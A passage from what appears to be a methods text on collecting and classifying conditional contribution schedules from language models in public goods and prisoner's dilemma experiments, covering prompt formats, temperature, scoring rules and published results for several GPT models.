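Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how much this can matter. They built artificial respondents for two American surveys of 100 questions each. One method drew every answer independently from the real distribution for that question, so the totals for each question were right but the combinations of answers were arbitrary. They then calculated the ratio of the distance between real respondents and their nearest artificial one to the distance between real respondents. A ratio of 1 would be as good as a second human sample. Independent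 answers scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, while a method that also copied how pairs of answers go together scored 1.04 and 1.09.

The problem is smaller when the answers at each level nearly agree. Suppose every answer is either 0 or 20. Let a be the share of 20s when the others give 0, and b the share of 20s when the others give 20. The share of matchers is then at least b − a and at most the smaller of b and 1 − a. In the example, a and b are both one half, so anywhere from none to half of the population could be matchers. If a is 5% and b is 95%, the share of matchers is between 90% and 95%, so separate prompts are enough to answer the question.

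Another difficulty is that fresh conversations may not contain any types to recover. When a person answers 0 in one line and 20 in another, both answers come from the same person, whereas fresh conversations share only the model and the prompt. If an agent will make each decision in deployment without any memory of the others, the separate distributions describe it completely. The link between answers matters when an agent keeps its notes or conversation from one decision to the next, because it may then act like one type throughout.

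The wording of the prompt does carry over, and researchers should use it. Foster also had models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by making the same choice as the other. Gemma 4 picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Half of the prompts listed each action first, so each action's overall share in one role was exactly half, which is also what theory predicts when the prizes are equal.

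A half-and-half split in the contribution task could have the same source. Suppose a researcher uses 12 wordings, and six always produce 0 while the other six always produce 20, at both levels of the others' contributions. The model is then responding to the wording and ignoring what the others contribute. If the wordings that produce 0 at one level produce 20 at the other, and vice versa, the model is responding to the others' contributions, but in opposite directions under different wordings. The researcher can tell these cases apart only by recording the wording with each answer and comparing the answers to each wording across the two levels.

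A compromise is to ask about the levels one after another in the same conversation. Wang and colleagues recommend this for tasks with several questions because it resembles how people make a series of decisions and because the smaller models stay more consistent. The answers remain linked, but the model can also see its earlier answers, as in Armstrong's experiment.

### Asking for a rule or a program

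A model can also state a rule instead of listing its answers. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to describe, in ordinary language, a strategy for a repeated public goods game in which each player could contribute either everything or nothing. They then called each model again to turn its description into Python code. This lets the model settle on a strategy before writing code, and a person can read the description before anyone deploys the agent.

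Willis and colleagues collected 512 strategies per model for each of two attitudes, Collective and Selfish, in each of three games, for a total of 9,216. They tested whether each strategy's code ran without errors and, if it failed, had the model write new code from the same description. They kept code with poor strategic logic, because correcting it would have replaced the model's behaviour with the researchers'.

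Querying a program takes almost no compute, so Willis and colleagues were able to test each one on all 5,461 possible records of three opponents over seven rounds. They ran each situation 30 times because some programs make random choices. Under the Collective attitude, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies were closest to the rule of cooperating only if all three opponents had cooperated in the previous round, while those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were closer to cooperating if at least one had.

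The program nearest the average of Claude's Collective strategies is practically a contribution schedule. After the first round, it contributes with a probability of 25% if none of the three opponents contributed in the previous round, 70% if one did, and 100% if two or three did. A researcher can read the whole schedule, including these probabilities, from a few lines of code, while estimating the probabilities from separate prompts would take many repetitions.

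These strategies were for 20 rounds, and the models were prompted to take particular attitudes, so the strategies do not measure what a model prefers in a single round when no attitude is assigned. For the one-shot game, a designer could ask for a function that takes the others' average contribution and returns a contribution between 0 and 20. Running it on every whole-number average from 0 to 20 gives a complete schedule.

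A schedule written as a program may be even tidier than one collected in a table, because "give what the others give" takes one line of code, while a hump-shaped schedule needs at least two cases. A model may also write a policy that reads well and then act differently when it faces an actual group. Programs seem best suited to agents that will themselves run on a written policy, and elsewhere they seem best as a supplement to the table.

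### What counts as a subject

In Zurich, 44 tables came from 44 people, but it is misleading to report 44 tables from one model as 44 subjects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) grants that fresh replies to the same prompt may be independent draws from that model's range of answers, but they are not independent in the way that different people are.

Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, separates three things that coincide in many human experiments. The unit of observation is one response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher samples or varies independently, which may be a session, a prompt or a model. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws the conclusion. If a researcher averages 20 runs per model to compare models, each model contributes one data point. Treating the individual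 responses as independent participants is pseudoreplication, which makes results look more certain than they are.

Suppose that 50 of 100 tables from one model rise with the others' contributions. The usual 95% confidence interval, about 40% to 60%, describes how often this model would produce a rising table for this prompt. Even a thousand more tables from this model would not make the interval apply to AI agents in general. Lin advises treating a comparison of fewer than five models as a description of those models only.

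Repeated samples differ mainly because of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of a word). The model gives each candidate token a score and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(score / temperature). If the whole answer is one token, either "0" or "20", and the score for "0" is higher by 2, the model answers 20 about 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 12% at 1, and 27% at 2. A researcher who read these percentages as shares of cooperators in a population would get a different share at each temperature, even though the model's scores are the same.

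It is therefore a mistake to raise the temperature until the answers look as varied as people's. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that model answers in an operations experiment clustered on a few options, and that a higher temperature brought their spread closer to that of human answers. But the wider spread comes from added randomness, which does not turn one model into a mixture of free riders and conditional cooperators.

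A low temperature doesn't guarantee uniform results. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes a simulated asset market with six different models, in which price bubbles formed in 55% of runs at a temperature of 0.3 and 52% at 1.0. Because the same six models took part in every run, the differences between them that the paper cites can't fully explain why only some runs had bubbles. Small random differences must also have grown as the models traded.

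Personas differ from repeated samples because they change the prompt. A persona can link separate answers, since the researcher can ask "the retired teacher" about every level. But the researcher chooses who is in the population, which partly determines the mix of types. Personas also don't reliably reproduce the variety among people. Kumagae and Kaneko gave six models the demographic attributes of real respondents, and the samples scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on their ratio. In the main tests, every model did worse than drawing each answer independently from the human totals.

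### Levels, order and repetitions

Using all 21 levels makes sense for a table or a program, because the extra lines add little work and the full set matches the human task. With separate prompts, five levels (0, 5, 10, 15 and 20) are a reasonable minimum. Asking only at 0 and 20 would make a hump-shaped schedule look like weak cooperation or free riding. A level that isn't a round number, such as 7, is also useful, because a model may match the others' contribution exactly at round numbers but not elsewhere.

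The lines of a table should appear in rising order in some runs, falling order in others and shuffled order in the rest. A model can't produce a slope in a shuffled table just by counting upwards. If the schedules flatten or become irregular when the lines are shuffled, the original order probably explains part of the slope. The sample prompt also asks for the unconditional contribution first, so that number is already in the context when the model starts the table. Some runs should therefore reverse the two decisions.

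Lin suggests either 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or setting a precision target in advance. Estimating a share of about one half to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 96 independent replies, and estimating it to within 5 points takes 384. Foster used 12 versions of each prompt, with 40 replies per version from models on local hardware and 10 from commercial ones. If repeating a version produces nearly the same reply each time, 12 versions with 10 replies each are far more informative than one version with 120.

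Wang and colleagues recommend the default temperature and a fixed random seed, the number that starts the random draws. For repeated samples, each run needs its own recorded seed, or the draws may repeat. Lin warns that answers can change even at a temperature of 0, because of rounding in the computation or an unannounced model update. Some services no longer offer the temperature setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores it, so a researcher who varied it could wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect on the answers.

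### Reasoning and unusable replies

Whether the model reasons before answering should be one of the experimental conditions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models became free riders in public goods games with an option to sanction others. Foster found that reasoning also made choices more uniform. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 were told to pick the less likely letter some of the time, but after reasoning, neither model picked it in any of its 3,840 replies. Repeating the same prompt may therefore reveal little variation in a reasoning model's answers.

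Reasoning can also make the difference between the formats less clear, because a model may work out a rule and then use it to fill in the table. Researchers should collect schedules with and without reasoning where possible, but it can't always be turned off. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users can't disable thinking on that model.

Researchers need a rule for handling refusals and unreadable replies before collection starts. They commonly discard these replies and keep asking until they have enough valid answers. This can bias the schedule if a model refuses more often at some levels of the others' contributions, for instance when the others give nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the proportion of invalid replies, but found that only four of the 12 published studies they reviewed did so. For contribution schedules, that proportion should be reported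 separately for each level.

Missing entries are a bigger problem in tables than in separate questions. If each of the 21 entries has an independent 1% chance of being unreadable, only 81% of tables will be complete. The researcher can ask for the whole table again, but should not fill a gap with the average of its neighbours, because that would create the smooth slope the task is meant to test for.

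### How many calls each format needs

The counts below assume 12 wordings with 10 repetitions each, and no replacements for invalid replies.

| Format | Calls for one schedule or set of levels | Calls for 120 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole table in one prompt | 1 | 120 |
| Separate prompts, 5 levels | 5 | 600 |
| Separate prompts, 21 levels | 21 | 2,520 |
| One conversation, 21 levels in turn | 21 | 2,520 |
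| Rule in words, then a program | 2 | 240 |

Asking questions separately uses more tokens and time, but not in proportion to the number of calls. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, compared the same formats on a survey of 16 questions. One prompt with all the questions used 723 input tokens, 16 separate prompts used 4,288, and 16 turns in one conversation used 8,216, because each turn repeats everything before it. With their largest model, the separate prompts took about twice as long as the single prompt, and the conversation took six times as long. They recommend the single prompt as a default, as long as researchers check it against the other formats for their own model and task.

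For contribution schedules, the table is the better main measure because it shows contributor types and matches the human experiment. Separate prompts at five levels of others' contributions can check the table's average slope. Together, the two methods take 720 calls per model. If the separate answers give a much flatter average slope, the table has probably exaggerated how strongly the model responds to others' contributions.

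## Scoring and classifying the schedules

A model that fills in the full table 120 times produces 120 schedules, each a list of 21 numbers. Researchers reduce these lists to a few scores, such as the slope, and sort whole schedules into types. Schedules with very different meanings can have the same slope, and the share of each type depends on where the researcher sets the boundaries between types.

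### Scores for a single schedule

Suppose the researcher asks about k levels of the others' average contribution. Write x for a level, c for the agent's contribution at that level, and x̄ and c̄ for the averages of each over all k levels. The three simplest scores are:

mean contribution: c̄ = (sum of all c) / k

intercept: c(0), the contribution when the others give nothing

slope: b = Σ(x − x̄)(c − c̄) / Σ(x − x̄)²

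The slope b is the slope of the straight line that best fits the schedule. The line's intercept, c̄ − b·x̄, can differ from the contribution the agent entered for the case where others contribute zero.

A correlation measures how consistently the contributions rise, rather than how steeply. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(c − c̄) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(c − c̄)²)

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, applies Pearson's formula after replacing each number with its rank in its own list. Tied numbers share the average of their ranks. Both correlations range from −1 to 1. An agent that gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 tokens when the others give 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 scores 1 on both, as does an agent that matches them in full.

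The table shows these scores for five schedules on the same five levels. The last column adds a score for shape, which is the contribution at 10 minus the average of the contributions at 0 and 20.

| Schedule | Mean | Intercept | Slope | Rank correlation | Middle minus ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
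| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10, 5, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Four of the five schedules have a slope of zero, including a free rider, an unconditional cooperator and a hump-shaped schedule. The mean separates the three flat schedules from one another, but it does not identify the hump, because an agent that gives 4 tokens at every level also has a mean of 4 and a slope of 0. The intercept distinguishes the two if the researcher uses the agent's actual entry for zero contributions by others, not the fitted value. The fitted line for the hump predicts 4 tokens at every level, which would make the agent look mildly generous to free riders when it gives them nothing.

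The rank correlation is undefined for a flat schedule because the formula divides zero by zero. Most software returns a missing value, and a script that skips missing values will drop every free rider from the average without warning.

Schedules with the same positive slope can differ just as much. An agent that gives 5 tokens more than the others, up to the maximum of 20, enters 5, 10, 15, 20 and 20. An agent that gives everything if everyone else does, and nothing otherwise, enters 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20. Both schedules have a slope of 0.8, like the steady riser in the table, but their means are 14 and 4.

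The first of those agents has a slope below 1 only because it cannot give more than 20. Eichenseer and Moser allowed for such limits with a Tobit regression, which treats an entry of 0 or 20 as possibly standing for a more extreme value that the limits ruled out. Of the 4,872 entries in their online experiment, 1,646 were 0 and 346 were 20. The average slope was 0.67 in an ordinary regression and 0.97 in the Tobit. The higher figure depends on the assumption that people who entered 0 would have gone lower if they could, but a free rider may have wanted to give nothing. For a language model, it seems better to report the ordinary slope first and the Tobit slope as a supplement.

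### Rules with fixed thresholds

Fischbacher and colleagues (2001) sorted schedules into four types. A free rider enters 0 in all 21 lines. A conditional cooperator's schedule either rises without ever falling or has a positive Spearman correlation significant at the 1% level. They identified hump-shaped schedules by eye and classified the rest as "other".

With 21 entries in a schedule, a rank correlation must be about 0.55 to be significant at the 1% level. Later studies typically use the 0.1% level, according to *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022), which raises the threshold to about 0.67. Because one person typed all 21 entries, they are not a random sample, and the test works as a convention for how consistently the entries must rise.

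The convention doesn't work when a schedule has only a few levels. Five different contributions can appear in 120 orders, of which one is a perfect rise and one a perfect fall, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/120, or 1.7%. No five-level schedule can therefore pass the test at the 1% level. A schedule that never falls still qualifies without the test, but 0, 4, 8, 7, 16 would be classified as "other" because of a single one-token dip.

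According to Eichenseer and Moser, Thöni and Volk's refinement uses the Pearson correlation and adds a fifth type, unconditional cooperators, defined by a constant contribution.

Switching to the Pearson correlation can change the classification when a schedule has one large exception. Suppose someone gives 20 tokens if the others give nothing, then 1 token at levels 1 to 5, 2 at levels 6 to 10, 3 at levels 11 to 15 and 4 above that. The rank correlation is 0.69, high enough to classify them as a conditional cooperator even at the 0.1% significance level. The Pearson correlation is −0.10, because it reflects how much larger the 20 is than the other entries. A researcher can also use the same Pearson cut-off however many levels a schedule has. The schedule with the one-token dip has a Pearson correlation of 0.94 and would pass any reasonable cut-off.

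The added type changes the label of every flat schedule above zero. An agent that always gives 20 is "other" under the 2001 rule and an unconditional cooperator under the refined one. The same applies to an agent that always gives 10 or 1, so it helps to report the mean contribution along with the label.

Fallucchi and colleagues point out that the refinement is mainly about the boundary between conditional cooperators and hump-shaped schedules. Someone who matches the others up to 14 tokens and then gives one token less for each further token, ending at 8, has a schedule with a clear peak. But its rank correlation is 0.77 and its Pearson correlation is 0.81, so it also counts as conditional cooperation on either measure, and the researcher has to decide which type takes priority.

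*New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* settles this by applying its criteria in a fixed order, testing for a hump before the conditional types. A hump must peak between the two ends, and both the rise before the peak and the fall after it must be significant at 5%. The schedule that peaks at 14 therefore counts as a hump. This test is also useless on five levels, where a peak in the middle leaves only three points on each side, counting the peak itself.

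Researchers also define free riders differently. The same paper lists studies that allowed free riders to contribute 1 token out of 20, studies that accepted an average contribution below 10% or 20% of the endowment, and studies that accepted anyone who never contributed more than 25%. In the Hungarian sample, loosening the criterion from contributing nothing to always contributing less than 25% raised the share of free riders from 6.8% to 10.6%.

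The paper's new categories also divide most of the people whom the 2001 rule calls conditional cooperators. Besides the exact matchers, 16.6% of the sample always gave at least as much as the others, 13.6% never gave more than the others, and 6.4% gave more at some levels and less at others. The paper calls the second group "conditional free riders". That name implies a judgement about what cooperation requires, so for comparisons it is clearer to report the slope and how often the agent's contribution fell below the others'.

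Some studies apply similar labels to actual play. *Corrupted by Reasoning* classifies language models as free riders when they contribute 5 tokens or fewer in a round, and as high contributors when they contribute 15 or more, so an exact matcher counts as a free rider if its partners average 5 tokens and as a high contributor if they average 15.

### Grouping similar schedules by computer

Clustering derives the types from the data. The researcher defines a distance between schedules, and an algorithm groups schedules that are close together. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2018), in *Identifying discrete behavioural types*, applied this method to six earlier experiments with 551 participants. All six experiments used the standard endowment, group size and return.

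Fixed rules had to classify a wide variety of schedules. The participants produced 397 different ones, and 381 people had a schedule nobody else had. Only two schedules were at all common, giving nothing and matching others' contributions exactly.

The distance between two schedules c and c′ was the sum of the differences in tokens over all levels:

d(c, c′) = Σ |c(x) − c′(x)|

Statisticians call this the Manhattan distance. The algorithm started with every schedule in a group of its own. At each step it merged the two groups whose union added least to the variation within groups, and it carried on until a chosen number of groups remained. With four groups, the result was:

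| Group | Share of the 551 | Typical schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Own-maximisers | 25.8% | Zero, or close to it |
| Strong conditional cooperators | 38.8% | Match the others one for one, or nearly |
| Weak conditional cooperators | 18.9% | Give about half of what the others give |
| Various | 16.5% | About half the endowment on average, with mixed patterns |

Dividing the participants into five groups separated 4.7% of them from the "various" group. These people give most or all of their tokens whatever the others do. No separate group of people with hump-shaped schedules emerged. Of the 39 people whose schedules were hump-shaped under the 2001 rule, 18 joined the own-maximisers and 13 joined the weak conditional cooperators.

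Fallucchi and colleagues compared the two classifications with the silhouette index. For each schedule, a is its average distance to the others of its own type and b is its average distance to those of the nearest other type. The index is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so it is positive when a schedule is closer on average to its own type than to any other. The index averaged 0.17 for the 2001 types and 0.40 for the four clusters. This comparison favours clustering somewhat, since the algorithm used the same distance measure to form the groups.

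A fairer check compares the groups on decisions that were not used to form them, such as unconditional contributions. Strong conditional cooperators contributed 10.0 tokens unconditionally on average, compared with 8.2 for weak ones. Under the 2001 rule, conditional cooperators and people with hump-shaped schedules did not differ significantly in their unconditional contributions.

Eichenseer and Moser provide a better test because their participants also played a second game, the sequential prisoner's dilemma. Clustering divided their online workers into 40.1% strong conditional cooperators, 38.8% weak conditional cooperators, 18.5% own-maximisers and 2.6% who gave a lot unconditionally. In the second game, almost 80% of the strong group cooperated conditionally, but only half of the weak group did. Thöni and Volk's single label for conditional cooperators hides this difference.

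Clusters depend on which schedules go into them, so adding 120 nearly identical schedules from one model may create a new group just through repetition. In their 2022 paper, Fallucchi and colleagues avoid re-clustering by assigning each schedule to the nearest of five standard ones: always 0, half of what the others give, exactly what the others give, always 10, and always 20. A researcher can apply that rule to a single schedule from a model.

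The rule clearly classifies four of the five example schedules. For example, the steady riser, 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, is 10 tokens from exact matching and 15 from half-matching, so it counts as strong conditional cooperation. The fifth schedule, the hump, ties because it is 20 tokens from both always giving 0 and half-matching. Measured on all 21 levels, a hump of the same shape is 100 tokens from always giving 0 and 72 from half-matching, so it would count as weak conditional cooperation.

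| Schedule | 2001 rule | Types of Thöni and Volk | Nearest standard schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | Free rider | Free rider | Own-maximiser |
| All 20 | Other | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional high contributor |
| All 10 | Other | Unconditional cooperator | Mid-range contributor |
| 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 | Conditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Strong conditional cooperator |
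| 0, 5, 10, 5, 0 | Hump-shaped | Hump-shaped | Own-maximiser or weak conditional cooperator |

Clustering therefore suits a study of how strongly agents respond to others, and is a poor choice for one that is looking for humps.

### When "other" is a large group

The leftover category was small in most of the human samples above, but it can be very large. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds in fixed groups of five, and each could contribute up to 12 lempiras per round. The researchers inferred each person's type from how their contributions followed what the rest of the group had given in the previous round, not from a contribution table.

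They classified 48.4% of the players as conditional cooperators, 8.5% as free riders and 3.1% as hump-shaped. The remaining 40.0% were "other".

A regression fitted by type predicts that people classified as "other" give about 9 of their 12 lempiras when their partners give nothing, and about 0.37 less for each lempira their partners give. Part of this pattern is built in, because the researchers had used the same contributions to sort people by slope. Even so, these were not mainly people who played at random, although a reader who saw only the label would probably assume they were.

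Some of the difference from the elicited samples must come from the data, because a player in a ten-round game can respond to the others' previous contributions only nine times, and only at levels the group happens to reach. The estimates also depend heavily on the statistical model. The average response is 0.74 lempiras per lempira in one of the paper's regressions, but almost zero in another that adds personal characteristics and a trend over the rounds, among other changes. A contribution table avoids this problem by having the player respond to every level of the others' contributions, with the levels fixed in advance.

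Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) also report a type of player in repeated games that earlier models had left out, and that makes up 21.4% of players. They analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people, grouping players by the shape of their contributions over time and modelling their choices as switches between cooperative and selfish intentions. When more than a few per cent of an AI model's schedules are classified as "other", it makes sense to plot those schedules and cluster them separately before treating them as errors.

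### Scoring repeated tables from one model

With a language model, the researcher should classify every table before averaging. If half of a model's tables contain only zeros and the other half match the other players' contributions exactly, the average table shows the model contributing half as much as the others, a pattern that none of the individual tables has.

| Others' average | Free-rider tables | Matching tables | Average of both |
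|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The average schedule has a slope of 0.5 and is identical to the standard schedule for a weak conditional cooperator, although no individual table looks like that. More generally, the average schedule of a mixture of free riders and exact matchers has a slope equal to the share of matchers. The Zurich average also rose steadily, even though about 30% of the students gave nothing whatever the others contributed.

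The difference matters to anyone who deploys the model because, when partners all give 20 tokens, a true weak conditional cooperator gives 10 every time, while the mixture gives either everything or nothing. A quick check is the standard deviation of answers at this highest contribution level, which is about 10 tokens for the mixture and close to zero for true weak conditional cooperators.

Published results for models in public goods games often show only averages. For example, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* plots cooperation rates by round, averaged over six to ten runs per model. A 50% average could mean that every run was half cooperative, or that half the runs were fully cooperative and the rest not at all.

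Each type's share should be given as a fraction of one model's tables, for example "60 of 120 tables from this model matched exactly". If there are several models, each needs its own row, because pooling them recreates the mixture problem across models.

The 21 entries in a table are not independent, so 120 tables do not provide 2,520 independent observations. Eichenseer and Moser dealt with this in their human data by clustering standard errors by person, which allows for any correlation between one person's answers. The equivalent for a model is to calculate one slope per table and then study how the slopes vary. If every table covers the same levels, the average of these slopes equals the slope of the averaged schedule, so starting with single tables does not change the average estimate.

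Tables that share a wording may also resemble one another. With 12 wordings and 10 repetitions of each, the researcher can average the slopes within each wording and then compute:

standard error = (standard deviation of the 12 averages) / √12

Suppose six wordings always produce exact matching and the other six always produce zeros, so the average slope is 0.5. Treating all 120 tables as independent gives a standard error of 0.046, while calculating it by wording gives 0.15, more than three times as large. The share of matching tables, also one half here, needs the same correction.

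Separate prompts do not yield whole schedules, but the researcher can still take the average answer at each level for one wording, calculate a slope from those averages, and repeat this for all 12. On the five levels used here, with m for the average answer at each level, the slope is

b = (10·m₂₀ + 5·m₁₅ − 5·m₅ − 10·m₀) / 250

The spread of the 12 slopes provides the standard error, as before.

Finally, the researcher needs to choose a classification rule before seeing the data. The rule proposed below is for five-level schedules. It keeps the strict definition of a free rider, uses cut-offs in tokens where significance tests fail, and separates out falling schedules, which the 2001 rule puts under "other". The first line that fits a schedule determines its type.

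| Check | Type |
|---|---|
| Every entry is 0 | Free rider |
| Every entry is at least 15 | Unconditional cooperator |
| The highest and lowest entries differ by 2 tokens or less | Flat, reported with its mean |
| Entries never fall before the peak or rise after it, and the peak is at least 3 tokens above both ends | Hump-shaped |
| Pearson correlation of at least 0.5 and slope of at least 0.2 | Conditional cooperator, reported with its slope |
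| Pearson correlation of −0.5 or lower and slope of −0.2 or lower | Falling |
| None of these | Other |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, as they are in the human studies. Researchers can show how much they matter by moving each one slightly and reporting how many tables change type. To compare a model with human samples, researchers should also classify its full 21-line tables using the rule that produced the human shares. Otherwise, a gap of 10 or 20 percentage points between the model and people could come from the scoring alone.

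## What schedules from language models have shown

Few researchers have collected anything like a contribution schedule from a language model, and their results differ widely. GPT-4o copied its partner's choice in almost every reply under one set of instructions, but cooperated whatever the partner did under another. Three other models mostly produced schedules that fell as the other players became more cooperative. Much of this variation comes from differences in the games and the wording, so the results don't yet show how any of the models behaves in general.

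### Two-player games

In *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a one-shot sequential prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 5 and the defector earned 50.

The prompt described the partner as another human, called the actions A and B, and set no goal. The model filled in five blanks in a single reply: its choice without knowing the partner's, its choice if the partner defected, its choice if the partner cooperated, and two predictions about what people would do. Bauer and colleagues sent each model this prompt 200 times in the summer of 2023. They compared the results with those of 96 people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment.

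| Behaviour as second mover | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 35.5% | 64% | 9% |
| Conditional cooperator | 29.5% | 29% | 38% |
| Mismatcher (does the opposite of the partner) | 34% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Unconditional defector | 1% | 2.5% | 47% |
| *Cooperation after cooperation* | 65% | 93% | 47% |
| *Cooperation after defection* | 69.5% | 68.5% | 16% |

The last two rows follow from the first four. Unconditional and conditional cooperators both cooperate after cooperation, while unconditional cooperators and mismatchers cooperate after defection. The unconditional cooperators cancel out in the difference between the two rates:

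gap = share of conditional cooperators − share of mismatchers

The gap is 24.5 percentage points for GPT-4, −4.5 for GPT-3.5 and 32 for people. (The human rates in the table differ by 31 because of rounding.)

This gap is the two-player equivalent of a slope, and it can mislead in the same way. GPT-4's gap is fairly close to the human gap, although GPT-4 mostly cooperated unconditionally and the largest group of people defected unconditionally. 63.5% of GPT-3.5's replies depended on the partner's choice, but in opposite directions that nearly cancelled out, so its gap is close to zero, as it would be for a model that ignored its partner.

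Some of GPT-3.5's apparent types may come from the layout of the prompt. The letter A always meant defecting, and the three decisions always appeared in the same order. In 41.5% of replies, GPT-3.5's letters alternated, as A-B-A or B-A-B. Independent answers with the same overall frequencies would have alternated in about 23% of replies. An A-B-A reply counts as mismatching and a B-A-B reply as conditional cooperation, so a tendency to alternate would inflate both types.

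There is also an economic reason to mismatch in this game. If the second mover cooperates after defection, they lose 5 points and the partner gains 40. If they cooperate after cooperation, they lose 20 and the partner gains only 25. An altruist who values the partner's points half as much as their own should therefore cooperate only with defectors. In the standard public goods game, the same altruist would have a flat schedule. Swapping the letters and the order of the questions would have helped separate these explanations, but Bauer and colleagues used a single wording.

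GPT-4's types are doubtful for a different reason. Its answers to cooperation and to defection appear to be unrelated. Across all replies, it cooperated 93% of the time after cooperation and defected 31.5% of the time after defection. If the two answers were unrelated, it would do both in 0.93 × 0.315 = 29.3% of replies. The observed share of conditional cooperators was 29%, and the other three shares are just as close to what unrelated answers would produce.

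The human shares are also fairly close to that pattern, but each pair of human answers at least comes from one person. For GPT-4, the four labels give no information beyond the two cooperation rates. Its second-mover answers were somewhat related to its unconditional choice, however. In replies where it cooperated after defection, it also cooperated unconditionally 98% of the time, compared with 67% in other replies.

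Bauer and colleagues also tested whether the choices and predictions in each reply were consistent with pursuing a single goal. They assumed that players value their partner's points, with a weight that depends on who is ahead. This model could explain 97% of GPT-4's replies and 79% of people's. It could also explain 72.5% of random answers, partly because they fitted the weights separately to each combination of choices. Only GPT-4's figure is well above this random baseline.

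### GPT-4o under different instructions

GPT-4o's choices were much more conditional in a similar game. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Wei Lu and three co-authors gave it six sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, 50 times each. They compared it with 112 people who had played the same six games in an earlier experiment. Each reply contained a choice as first mover, a choice as second mover for each possible first move, and three predictions.

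The researchers also tested other instructions, two further-trained versions of GPT-4o, and two small reasoning models. For these, the researchers report average cooperation rates but don't show how the answers combine within a reply, so the last column below gives the range of possible shares of conditional cooperators, using the limits described above for separate prompts.

| Agent | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Possible share of conditional cooperators |
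|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 6% | 25–31% |
| GPT-4o, instructions adapted for a model | 98% | 2% | 96–98% |
| GPT-4o, original human instructions | 95% | 95% | 0–5% |
| GPT-4o, told to be self-interested | 100% | 34% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, told to be moral | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, trained to be selfish | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, trained to be moral | 89% | 6% | 83–89% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 0% | 1% |
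| o4-mini | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Without further training, GPT-4o cooperated with cooperators in at least 95% of replies under all four sets of instructions. Its response to defection depended almost entirely on the wording. Under the adapted instructions it looked like a nearly pure conditional cooperator, but under the original human instructions it cooperated with defectors as often as with cooperators.

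Lu and colleagues describe their results as robust to this change, since the model cooperates a great deal either way. That is reasonable if the question is whether GPT-4o cooperates more than people. But the model's schedule changes greatly, with the gap between the two rates falling from 96 points to zero.

The adapted prompt may have suggested the conditional pattern. It ended with two sample answers to show the format, and the first began "1 | 1 | 0", which means cooperating first, answering cooperation with cooperation, and answering defection with defection. The researchers also capped replies at 20 characters, so GPT-4o couldn't reason in writing before answering. Their description implies that they kept the samples when they switched to the human instructions. If so, copying can't be the whole explanation.

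The adapted prompt also told the model to choose whatever would maximise its points. A second mover always earns more by defecting, so GPT-4o went against this instruction when it cooperated. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated under the same prompt, but they may have been following the instruction more than showing selfishness. A more strongly worded prompt, which told GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, raised its rate of cooperation with defectors from 2% to 34% of replies.

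GPT-4o also responded less than people to changes in the payoffs. Across the six games, the share of people who cooperated after the other player had cooperated ranged from 15% to 50%, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 90% and 100%. Telling GPT-4o that each point was worth $50 or $5,000 instead of 50 cents made little difference, although the money was hypothetical in every version.

### Agents with a known disposition

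Researchers can use the two trained versions of GPT-4o to check the method because they chose these agents' dispositions, which they can't do with human subjects. They trained each version on 400 worked examples of sequential prisoner's dilemmas. The selfish agent's examples showed choices that maximised its own expected points, while the moral agent's showed choices that gave equal weight to its own points and to what it would earn if both players followed its strategy.

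The selfish agent defected every time as second mover in all six games. In five of them, the moral agent always cooperated after cooperation and never after defection. In the sixth, it cooperated in 32% of its replies to cooperation and 38% of its replies to defection.

That exception makes sense given the payoffs. In the sixth game, players who both cooperated earned 45 points each, while a defector facing a cooperator earned 90 and the cooperator earned 10. If each player were equally likely to be the defector, both would average 50 points from the unequal outcome, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. An agent that evaluates its rule by what would happen if everyone followed it therefore has less reason to cooperate in response to cooperation.

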